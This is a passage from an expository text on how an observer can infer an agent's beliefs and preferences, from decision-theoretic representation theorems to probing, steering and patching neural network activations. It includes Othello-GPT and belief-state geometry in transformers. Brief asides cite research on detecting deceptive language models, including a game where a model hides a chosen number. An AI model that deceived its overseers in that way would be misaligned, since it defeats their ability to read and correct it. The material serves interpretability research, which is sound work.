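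When *c* = 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the zero and unit of utility change. Any other value of *c* mixes utility into probability. Suppose that the inspection agent, before deciding, gives equal credence to inspecting and skipping, and gives a fault credence 0.2 either way. The utility of the sure proposition is then 0.1 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.5. Taking *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.8 satisfies all three conditions and gives the following numbers:

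| Proposition | *P* | *V* | *P′* | *V′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects a faulty machine | 0.10 | 9 | 0.44 | 2.05 |
| Inspects a sound machine | 0.40 | −1 | 0.16 | −2.50 |
| Skips a faulty machine | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Skips a sound machine | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

On the new numbers, the agent still prefers to inspect, since inspecting has an average utility of 0.83 and skipping has 0. But its credence in a fault is now 0.52 instead of 0.2, so the two interpretations differ on whether the agent considers a fault more likely than not. In the new interpretation, the agent also treats its own inspection as strong evidence of a fault, with a credence of 0.73 if it inspects and 0.2 if it skips.

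Agents whose utilities have no upper or lower limit are an exception. Broome notes that *c* must be zero for them, because any other value would make some probabilities negative. The exception does not apply to an agent with a finite payoff table.

The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right to leave credences open, since reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to fix someone's beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he settles the credences by adding a separate ranking of propositions by how confident the agent is in them. If this ranking also meets certain conditions, only one probability function fits both it and the preference ranking, and the utilities are fixed apart from their zero and unit. Richard Bradley gets the same result by adding preferences about "if… then…" propositions. Joyce's proposal is more useful to an observer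 with access to an agent's internals, since they might supply the confidence ranking.

### Agents that may be irrational

Representation theorems show that certain agents behave as if they were maximising expected utility, but not that they actually do so. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems are the wrong foundation for this purpose, among others, because they can't explain what degrees of belief and utilities are. Real agents also make mistakes, and an observer who allows for mistakes can interpret the same choices in many more ways.

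Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study an observer who already knows an agent's complete policy and wants to know what the agent is trying to achieve. They model the agent as a reward function, which represents what it really wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything else about how the agent decides, including biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if the planner turns that reward function into the agent's policy.

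Their basic result is that an observed policy rules out no reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that policy whatever reward it receives.

Suppose the inspection agent inspects whenever it hears a rattle and skips when it doesn't. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises expected reward | 9 for inspecting a faulty machine, −1 for inspecting a sound one |
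| Ignores the reward and follows the rule | 0 for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the rule, 0 for breaking it |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the rule, 0 for breaking it |
| Minimises expected reward | −9 for inspecting a faulty machine, 1 for inspecting a sound one |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs in the middle degenerate. The last pair reverses the sensible one. It describes an agent that hates catching faults, enjoys wasting inspections, and reliably acts against those preferences.

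Choosing the simplest pair, as scientists often do with theories that fit the data equally well, does not reliably rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three degenerate pairs takes only a few extra lines of code once the policy is available, so all three are close to this minimum. This holds even if the shortest way to write down the policy is to calculate expected utilities, because a degenerate planner can contain that whole calculation and still ignore the reward it receives.

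The sensible pair probably takes more information to describe, because the description has to specify which of the agent's choices are mistakes and how bad they are. For humans, this would include why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. The claim about the reversed pair doesn't depend on it, since that pair adds only two minus signs to the sensible one and is therefore about equally simple. The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. It holds for any language in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number are short.

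### What further assumptions and wider tests can add

People often agree in their judgements of what others want and when others make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Lewis's principles of rationalisation and charity are assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be enough to make these judgements.

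One common assumption is that an agent is noisily rational, choosing each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of that action's value. If the expected gain from inspecting is 1.0, such an agent inspects 73% of the time. This assumption rules out the planner that ignores rewards and the one that minimises them. It would also separate the interpretations that give the inspection agent credences of 0.2 and 0.4. After another rattle, they imply gains of 2.6 and 2.17, and so inspection rates of 93% and 90%. But this separation depends on the amount of noise staying fixed, because an observer who let it vary with the evidence could make the rates match again. Noisy rationality also treats errors as random, so an agent that repeatedly makes the same mistake will look as if it wants the result.

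An agent's mistakes can reveal what it values if the observer knows what kind of mistakes it makes. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated an agent choosing between a large reward on the far side of a hole and a smaller one nearby. A rational agent always went around the hole to the large reward, so its path was the same whether or not the small reward was worth anything. A short-sighted agent went for the small reward whenever it was worth something, so its path showed whether the small reward had any value.

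New environments can also separate interpretations that agree in the old one. If a manual gives the chance of a fault as 0.15 and the inspection agent adopts that figure, the original payoffs imply an expected gain of 0.5 and the rival payoffs an expected loss of 0.46. The agent's choice would then show which payoffs fit. This inference relies on the assumption that the agent's credence matches the manual's figure. Without such an assumption, the observer may only be able to put limits on what an agent will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive such limits for agents that use a model of the world to guide their behaviour.

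A more systematic approach is to give an agent many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent is competent at enough goals, its policy determines the probabilities of what its actions will lead to. The goals consist of up to *n* steps, and the agent's chance of reaching each one must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the observer can then recover it with an error of at most

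$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.2, goals of up to 101 steps, and an agent that does only half as well as possible, the error is at most 0.08.

The observer gets these numbers by offering goals that the agent can reach in either of two ways. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) uses a particularly simple kind, which could be applied to a series of similar machines, each with the same independent chance *p* of being faulty. The agent would bet either that the next *r* machines are all faulty or that the next *s* are all sound. Betting on the faulty machines shows that the agent takes *p*<sup>*r*</sup> to be at least (1 − *p*)<sup>*s*</sup>. An agent with credence 0.2 that any given machine is faulty would bet on seven sound machines over one faulty one (0.21 against 0.20), but on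 one faulty machine over eight sound ones (0.20 against 0.17). Those two choices put its credence between about 0.188 and 0.203, and longer runs would narrow the range.

Richens and colleagues assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, and that reaching it counts the same however the agent gets there. This serves the same purpose as state-independent utility in Savage's theory, though they don't assume that the agent obeys Savage's conditions or any similar ones. If the agent secretly cared twice as much about winning with faulty machines, it would switch bets at a different point and the observer would infer the wrong credence.

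What an agent's choices reveal also depends on how many steps its goals take. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good only at goals it can reach with its next action, then even if it is perfect at them, its choices reveal which action is most likely to succeed but nothing more about the probabilities.

Competence is also a demanding assumption when the goal is to find credences, because it ties the agent's policy to how the world actually works. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers agents that aren't fully competent. Such an agent's policy can look competent under a false model of the world, so a procedure that uses only the policy isn't guaranteed to recover the true probabilities. The false model might still describe what the agent believes, but the policy alone wouldn't show that it does.

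*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that when the observer knows neither the agent's goal nor its model, behaviour can't determine both without further assumptions. Even when the observer knows the goal and the agent is competent, the result of Richens and colleagues doesn't show how the agent represents the recovered probabilities internally, or whether it represents them at all.

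## Reading a state out of a network and testing whether the agent uses it

An observer with access to an agent's activations can look for the agent's probabilities there, rather than only calculate which probabilities would account for its choices. Suppose the inspection agent is now a trained neural network that takes in sensor readings and payoffs and decides whether to inspect. Its internal numbers have no labels, so the observer trains a probe to predict the agent's credence from its activations. The observer then changes those activations to test whether the agent's choices change as they would if its credence had changed.

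### Fitting a probe

The observer runs the network on many machines and records the activations at one layer. For each machine, this gives a long list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

The probe's reading can be any number, but a credence must lie between 0 and 1. The observer can therefore treat the reading as the log-odds of a fault, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and convert it to a credence. For example, a reading of −1.39 gives a credence of 0.2. The probe's weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and moving the activations along that direction raises the reading.

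A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples, so only its score on unseen cases counts, preferably on new kinds of case. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how strongly a language model prefers some tasks to others. They fitted each probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on 1,000 more and tested it on another 1,000. In a harder test, they left a whole topic, such as maths or fiction, out of the training data and tested the probe on that topic.

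The observer also has to decide what the probe should predict. In the earlier example, the designer misjudged the sensor, so the agent computes 0.2 when the real chance of a fault is 0.125. If the observer trains a probe on whether machines turned out to be faulty, the probe will learn to output 0.125, which is not the agent's credence. To find the 0.2, the observer needs a hypothesis about how the agent updates, and must train the probe on the credences that the hypothesis implies.

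An observer who wants to know what a model believed at some moment should read the activations from that moment, before asking it anything. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a language model is asked to secretly pick a number from 1 to 10, say only "DONE", and reveal the number later. If the model's replies involve no randomness until the final answer, every run reaches the final question in the same state, yet the answers can differ. The model therefore can't have settled, before the question came, on the number it reveals.

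A good score on unseen cases shows that the activations carry the information in a form the probe can extract. It doesn't show that the network worked the information out. In the inspection agent, let *r* be 1 if the sensor picks up a rattle and 0 if it doesn't. If the credence before the reading is 0.1, the log-odds afterwards are

$$-3.99 + 2.60\,r$$

A linear probe on the raw sensor reading gives the correct credences of 0.2 after a rattle and 0.02 after silence, although the sensor contains no credence. Finding the same numbers in the network's activations would therefore be weak evidence that the network represents a credence. The evidence would be stronger if the probe tracked the credence over many days, because the chance of a new fault each night makes the correct credence a nonlinear function of the readings, which a linear probe on the raw readings could not match.

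An untrained network is another useful control. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly keep different inputs distinct even when their weights are random. A probe may therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing, so only the improvement after training is evidence of what the network learned. Gilg and colleagues also compared their language-model probe with a probe on a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into numbers summarising its content. If the encoder probe had predicted the preferences equally well, the original probe might have been detecting only what each task was about.

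### Changing the state

None of these controls shows that the agent uses the information. For that, the observer has to intervene. If *w* has length 1, the three most common interventions replace *h* with the following:

- Steering: *h* + *cw*, which pushes the activations along the probe's direction by an amount *c*.
- Removal, or ablation: *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*, which deletes whatever lies along that direction.
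- Transplanting, or patching: *h* + (*w*·*h*′ − *w*·*h*)*w*, which replaces it with the value from another run, *h*′.

Steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour. A large enough push in any direction might disrupt a network, so Gilg and colleagues also tried equally large pushes in random directions, which had no effect. But a direction can influence behaviour for many reasons. Shkolnikov points out that an intervention can make a model's answers more or less truthful without showing that the model favours false answers because they mislead people. Likewise, a direction that makes the inspection agent inspect more often could represent its credence, its payoffs or simply its decision.

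Removing a direction tests whether the network needs it. If this hurts performance more than removing a random direction does, the network probably relied on it. If performance holds up, the network may not use the direction, or it may have a backup.

Transplanting allows more exact predictions. Suppose the observer takes the credence of 0.018 from a silent morning, when the agent skipped the inspection, and transplants it into a run with a rattle. The expected gain from inspecting falls from 1.0 to −0.82, so the agent should skip. The observer then repeats the transplant in a run where an inspection costs 0.1 instead of 1. The expected gain is now 10 × 0.018 − 0.1 = 0.08, so the agent should inspect. If the direction encoded the decision to skip, the agent would skip both times.

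### The Othello network

The best-known demonstration of this procedure used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's trapped discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves with legal ones. It learned to do this with high accuracy, although it was never given the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Othello-GPT to a crow that calls out legal moves while other people play. If the players found seeds by the crow's perch arranged like the discs on the current board, they would suspect that the crow was keeping track of the game.

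Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board in the network's activations. Linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear ones recovered the board. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the probe, rather than the network, might have been computing the board from the moves. So Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for instance one with a disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. The probe's own computation would not explain this change, because the network predicts moves without the probe.

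The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify each disc as black or white. In 2023, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts, Nanda and colleagues found that the network does encode the board linearly, and they could change its moves by simple vector arithmetic. Their probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that this code is more natural for a network that plays both sides in turn, since the rules for a legal move depend only on whose disc is whose. Converting "mine" to "black" also requires knowing whose turn it is. If +1 stands for "mine" and for "black to move", and −1 for the opposites, a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, which a linear probe can't compute. So when a probe fails, the network may still encode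 the information in other terms.

Where the observer intervenes also matters. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as updating its representation of the board and then using it to find legal moves. An edit made after the second step can change the output without changing the reasoning. *MetaOthello* (2026), which studies networks that learned several versions of the rules, found this effect at the last layer, where an intervention only relabelled the moves that earlier layers had worked out.

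The Othello-GPT experiment demonstrates only the method. The moves completely determine the board, so the network does not need degrees of belief about it, and the experiment did not measure whether the network valued one position over another.

### What a state is about

Information alone does not settle what a state represents. A state that carries information about faults also carries information about rattles, how recently the machine was serviced and whether it will break down tomorrow, because these are correlated. How the agent uses the state narrows the options. If the agent multiplies the state's value by the payoff for catching a fault, the state is working as a credence in a fault, even if it correlates more closely with rattles. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation in several fields, similarly argues that information in one brain area plays no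 part in explaining behaviour if it never reaches the rest of the system.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Using correct information helps explain a system's successes, and misrepresentation helps explain its failures. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. The error might be explained by saying that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, but this explanation makes sense only if the model's activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

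*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third requirement, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. The inspection agent gives this some support, since it acts the same with a mistaken credence of 0.9 as with the correct credence of 0.2, and most of its inspections find nothing even when its credence is correct. But an observer still needs to be able to say that an agent's credence of 0.2 is wrong when the real chance is 0.125, because a state that matched the facts by definition could not be a credence.

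### Four standards for a belief

Testing whether a network represents beliefs requires more specific criteria than testing whether it represents parts of speech. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that a belief-like state in a language model should be accurate, coherent, uniform and used by the model. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

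Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein require it because true beliefs should help to explain why the model succeeds. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, as Lewis's Principle of Charity does, but concluded that this would be much harder to test. Accuracy isn't enough because a test needs questions with settled answers, and on those questions many other properties correlate with truth, such as being easy to verify online. A probe could be detecting one of those properties instead. Some probes that scored well on true and false statements failed once the statements included the word "not".

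A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and doesn't depend on how claims are worded. If the decoded credence in a fault is 0.2, the credence in no fault should be 0.8. Without some coherence, an observer couldn't say that the model has one view of the world. An observer can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough to show that the decoded credences are the model's own, because what most Westerners believe might also be roughly coherent, and so is the set of claims that would be true in some imaginary world.

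Uniformity requires the same decoder to work across subjects. An observer most wants to read a model's beliefs on subjects where the truth is unknown, and must then rely on a decoder developed on subjects where the truth is known. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement, and allow that a model might track the truth in a more piecemeal way. A direction that records how widely people accept a claim could be just as uniform as one that records whether the claim is true.

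The use standard requires the state to guide the model's output in the way a belief would. Suppose a model recommends a $50 record player over a $75 one to someone who wants to save money. If an observer pushes the model's state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model should start to recommend the $75 one as the cheaper choice. On its own, this standard would count any state that affects the output as a belief, including a decision. Use is also harder to test for beliefs than for representations of an Othello board, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. For example, more accurate beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but they would lead the two models to say different things.

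Herrmann and Levinstein match their accuracy criterion to Harding's information criterion, and their use criterion to her use criterion. They think they don't need a separate misrepresentation criterion, because any state that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly. Their coherence and uniformity criteria have no counterpart in Harding's list, which has to cover properties, such as grammatical number, that don't need to obey the laws of probability.

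### Standards for a utility

A utility of 9 for catching a fault is neither true nor false, so it can't be checked against facts about the world. Gilg and colleagues look for an evaluative representation, which tracks how favourable something is to the model in its current context (that ice cream is good, for example, rather than that it is cold). They set three tests: the state should predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, it should respond differently to a task when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and steering it should change the model's choices. They report that a direction in the language model Gemma-3-27B passes all three.

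The probe is now judged by how well it predicts the agent's preferences instead of by its accuracy. The correct answers come from the agent's own choices, so any mistake in the utilities that the observer fitted to those choices carries over to the probe.

Coherence takes a different form for utilities. Since the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, the observer should compare the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. A probe that outputs 20, 2 and 0 for the inspection agent's payoffs of 9, 0 and −1 has found the same utilities, because the upper gap is nine times the lower one in both cases. The probe should also assign a gamble between two outcomes the average of their utilities, weighted by the agent's credences. Uniformity would require one decoder to work for very different outcomes, so that the observer can compare, say, a breakdown with a delayed delivery.

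Gilg and colleagues' tests do not distinguish a utility from an expected utility, and their definition covers both. For example, the inspection agent's expected gain predicts the agent's choices, changes when the payoffs change, and would alter those choices if someone steered it. To rule out an expected utility, the observer would also have to check, as with the hand-coded agent, that the state stays the same when only the evidence changes.

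The observer can test whether the agent uses a state as a utility by changing the state and checking whether the effect is larger when the agent thinks the outcome more likely. For example, raising the payoff for catching a fault from 9 to 14 should add 1 to the expected gain from inspecting at a credence of 0.2, and 4.5 at a credence of 0.9. Changing a direction that only makes inspecting more attractive would have the same effect at both credences.

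### States the network would never enter

These tests assume that a network behaves normally after an edit. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often create activations unlike any the network produces by itself. Suppose that its natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal position of (1, 0) with the vertical position of (0, 1) gives the point (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that swapping coordinates eventually creates points outside almost any shape, and they found similar shifts with three popular methods on real networks.

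They also built a small circuit in which the result is misleading. It sorts inputs into two classes, and adding the average difference between the classes changes an input's classification from one to the other. But in one of the two cases, this works only by switching on a unit that is inactive for every natural input. In another example, an edit that looks harmless in one context causes an unexpected output in a different one.

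The transplant from the silent morning has this weakness. Because a sound machine can always develop a fault overnight, the inspection agent's credence after a rattle is never below 0.13. Setting it to 0.018 while other activations still register the rattle creates a combination that has never occurred in the network. A safer test raises the cost of an inspection to 1.5. Inspecting then has an expected gain of 0.5 at a credence of 0.2 and an expected loss of 0.2 at a credence of 0.13, so the agent should inspect in the first case and skip in the second. Both credences can follow a rattle, so the observer can transplant one into a run with the other and stay within the network's normal range.

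An unnatural state doesn't always invalidate an experiment. Grant and colleagues consider a shift away from natural activations harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. They also trained interventions to produce activations close to natural ones that have the intended values. In a language model, this made the edited activations more natural without making the intervention less accurate. In small artificial networks, interventions that stayed closer to natural activations also tended to transfer better to new cases.

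### Mappings that find too much

Another worry is that an observer with a flexible enough method can find almost any structure in a network. This worry is clearest in work on causal abstraction, a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. An observer maps the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and the mapping is good if changing a state has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable. In practice, a computer searches for a good mapping.

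Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions and with no limit on the mapping, any network that performs a task implements any algorithm for that task. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". With a complex enough mapping, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task even to models with random weights, which can't do the task. If credences could be mapped as freely, an observer could find a credence of 0.2 in a network that had never learned anything about machines.

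Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but defend the approach. They are willing to call even a contrived mapping an implementation, because it gives the observer real control over the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new circumstances, and that a mapping that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do so. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used only linear mappings and found that the variables they located helped predict a model's performance on altered tasks, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

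Restricting the search to linear mappings doesn't remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear mapping can join a direction that merely registers something to an unrelated direction that controls the output. Suppose that one unit in the inspection agent registers whether a machine is red (+1) or blue (−1), and that nothing else in the network reads this unit. A separate direction pushes the agent towards inspecting. A red machine and a blue one differ by 2 on the colour unit and may not differ at all on the inspection direction. But if the observer transplants the component along the diagonal between these two directions from the red machine's run into the blue machine's, the blue machine's run moves by 1 on each. If this is enough to make the agent inspect, as it may be, colour will appear to control inspection.

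Sutter, Yao and colleagues deliberately created such an effect in a language model by making the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. They also found a more plausible example in Llama 3.1-8B, where a mapping appeared to locate the "carry the one" step of two-digit addition in two dimensions. Intervening on those dimensions changed the tens digit correctly, but removing them lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model could therefore add almost as well without the dimensions that supposedly did the carrying, although it may have had a backup.

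For further evidence, the researchers moved the activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded the output at each. For a real grammatical feature, the original activations for singular subjects lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and those for plural subjects lay in the region that produced plural verbs. For the false carrying step, the activations for additions with and without a carry were separate, but both lay in a region where the intervention did not change the answer. An observer who thinks a direction carries the inspection agent's credence can make the same check. If the observer is right, the activations from ordinary mornings when the agent inspects should already lie in the region where the intervention produces inspections.

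## Probabilities tracked inside trained networks

Degrees of belief matter when an agent's observations leave the state of the world uncertain. This never happens in Othello, where the moves fully determine the board. Researchers can instead build an uncertain world whose probabilities they know. They can then calculate the exact credences a perfect reasoner would hold after any sequence of observations, train a network in that world without showing it those credences, and check whether a probe recovers them from the network's activations.

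### Why training might produce belief states

After ten mornings with the same machine, the inspection agent has heard one of 1,024 possible sequences of rattles and silences. To choose well, it needs only one number from that history, its current credence in a fault. If two histories lead to the same credence, the agent should take the same action today and reach the same credence tomorrow after any given reading. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because keeping the rest of the history would not improve any later decision.

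A recurrent network has a natural place to keep a summary like this. It reads its inputs one at a time and computes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the latest input. Belief states follow the same pattern, since each one depends only on the previous one and the latest action and observation. The link is especially simple for a network that only has to estimate value. If *V*(*k*) is the value of being in state *k* and *b*(*k*) is the credence in that state, the correct estimate is

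$$V = \sum_{k} b(k)\,V(k)$$

so a network whose hidden state was the belief state would only need to multiply and add.

None of this requires a network to compute a belief state, because getting the values right may take less information than a full belief state contains.

### Networks trained only on reward

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks by Q-learning. In one task, an agent at the end of a long corridor sees a sign that shows whether the treasure lies up or down, and has to remember the direction until it reaches the junction. The researchers estimated the mutual information (how many bits one variable gives about another) between the network's hidden state and the correct belief state. Unlike a linear probe, this measure can detect a relationship of any form.

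In a corridor of length 50, a hidden state could reveal at most about 6.7 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Mutual information and reward had a correlation of 0.82 over training. But an agent that has seen the sign and kept track of its steps can be certain where it is, so this version of the task involves no intermediate credences. In another version, where the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time, the correlation was 0.55.

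A network that only stored its history would get the highest possible score without working out any probabilities, because the history determines the correct belief state. Lambrechts and colleagues ran a further experiment that counts against this explanation of the results. They added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. A full record of the history would preserve the information about these variables too. During training, however, the hidden states came to carry more information about beliefs that mattered for the reward and less about beliefs that didn't. With four irrelevant variables, the hidden states still carried more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

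In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) used a network that took no actions. They simulated an experiment in which mice smell an odour and usually get a drop of liquid as a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, 10% of trials had no reward, so if none had come after two seconds, it might be late or might not come at all. The correct belief state was a probability distribution over 25 states, which represented how far the animal was through a trial or a pause. The network had 50 units, and its only task was to estimate future reward.

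A linear regression on the trained network's activity explained 76% of the variance in the correct belief states, in sessions not used to fit it. This result was not an obvious consequence of the training, because the network had to output only one number and the belief state has 25. But the same regression explained 50% of the variance for untrained networks, so much of the score came from the network's structure and inputs.

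Two of their other findings show that a good score can mean little. Networks with only two units estimated value as well as larger ones, but their activity revealed much less about the belief states. The researchers also built networks with fixed random recurrent connections and trained only the final step from activity to value. With suitable random connections, these networks estimated value almost as well as the fully trained ones, and a linear regression could recover belief states from them too. Their activity retained traces of past inputs for long enough that the regression, rather than the network, could compute the belief state.

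The two kinds of network differed in how quickly their activity settled after an odour. If no reward has come within 14 steps of the odour, none is coming, and the correct belief state returns to its resting point by the next step. The best network with random connections took about 200 steps to settle, whereas the fully trained ones took 49 on average. An observer should therefore check both that a decoded credence has the right value at each moment and that it changes when it should.

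A degree of belief should also affect how much weight an agent gives to new evidence. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024) trained agents to steer towards a target they saw only briefly, using noisy cues about their own movement. One design had a recurrent module to track the situation and a separate module, without memory, to choose actions. Its internal estimate combined a prediction based on the agent's last action with the latest observation, giving more weight to the more reliable of the two, much as Bayes's rule requires. Agents without this division learned the rule less efficiently, so a network's design can affect how closely its states resemble beliefs.

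### Belief states in a small transformer

Networks that only predict the next symbol have a different reason to track beliefs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain it with a simple hidden Markov process, a system that moves between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each move. This one repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Its hidden state is its position in that pattern.

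An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each position a credence of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is 0. It was either the fixed 0, which is certain to be 0, or the random digit, which is 0 half the time. The fixed 0 is therefore twice as likely, and the observer has credence 2/3 that the fixed 1 comes next. Continuing in this way gives only seven possible belief states:

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
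|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After either "1, 0" or "0, 1", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0 in both cases, an observer who has seen "1, 0, 0" can be sure that a 1 comes next, while one who has seen "0, 1, 0" can be sure that another 0 does. A network that kept only its prediction for the next digit would lose a distinction it needs one step later. Training on next-symbol prediction therefore favors networks that keep track of the whole belief state.

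The three credences in each row add up to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. To look for the triangle in a network, Shai and colleagues recorded the activations for every possible input, calculated the correct belief state for each input, and used linear regression to predict the belief states from the activations.

Their main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three symbols. It stays in the same state with probability 0.9, and each state produces its own symbol 85% of the time. An observer never becomes certain of the state, and the possible belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 64 activations at each position to predict the next symbol. The regression found a two-dimensional plane in those activations on which the same fractal appeared. It still appeared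 when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they randomly shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce the fractal from just any data.

In that process, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief state, so the network might have been storing only its prediction. A second process produces two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same prediction for the next digit, so the prediction alone doesn't determine the belief state. The distances between the decoded belief states matched those between the correct ones (*R*² = 0.95) much better than they matched the differences between next-digit predictions (*R*² = 0.31). The regression succeeded only when it used the activations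 of all the layers together.

Shai and colleagues note that a hand-built transformer can solve the second process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. The task therefore doesn't require a linear representation, which makes its presence in trained networks an empirical finding. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether the network arrives at its belief states by Bayesian updating.

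### How transformers compute the update

Bayes's rule works through the evidence in order, and each step needs the result of the last. A transformer handles all positions in parallel, and its attention mechanism lets each position add up information from earlier ones. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers cope with this, using the same family of three-state processes. They found that attention computes approximately

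$$\Pr(S) + \sum_{i} \bigl[\Pr(S \mid z_i) - \Pr(S)\bigr]$$

where *S* is the current hidden state and *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the symbol at position *i*. Each symbol adds the correction that it would justify if it were the only symbol the network had seen.

In one of their settings, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.7 and produces that state's own symbol 60% of the time. Seeing the symbol A raises the credence in A's state from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.27. An A one step further back contributes only 0.55 times as much, because the state may have changed since. For an unbroken run of As, the two methods give these credences:

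| Number of As | Sum of separate corrections | Bayes's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Very many | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Under Bayes's rule, the effect of another A depends on what the observer already believes. The sum leaves out this dependence, so its results are overconfident. The next part of the layer, a small network that works on each position separately, then adjusts these results to approximately the correct belief states. A probe would therefore give different numbers at different points in the layer.

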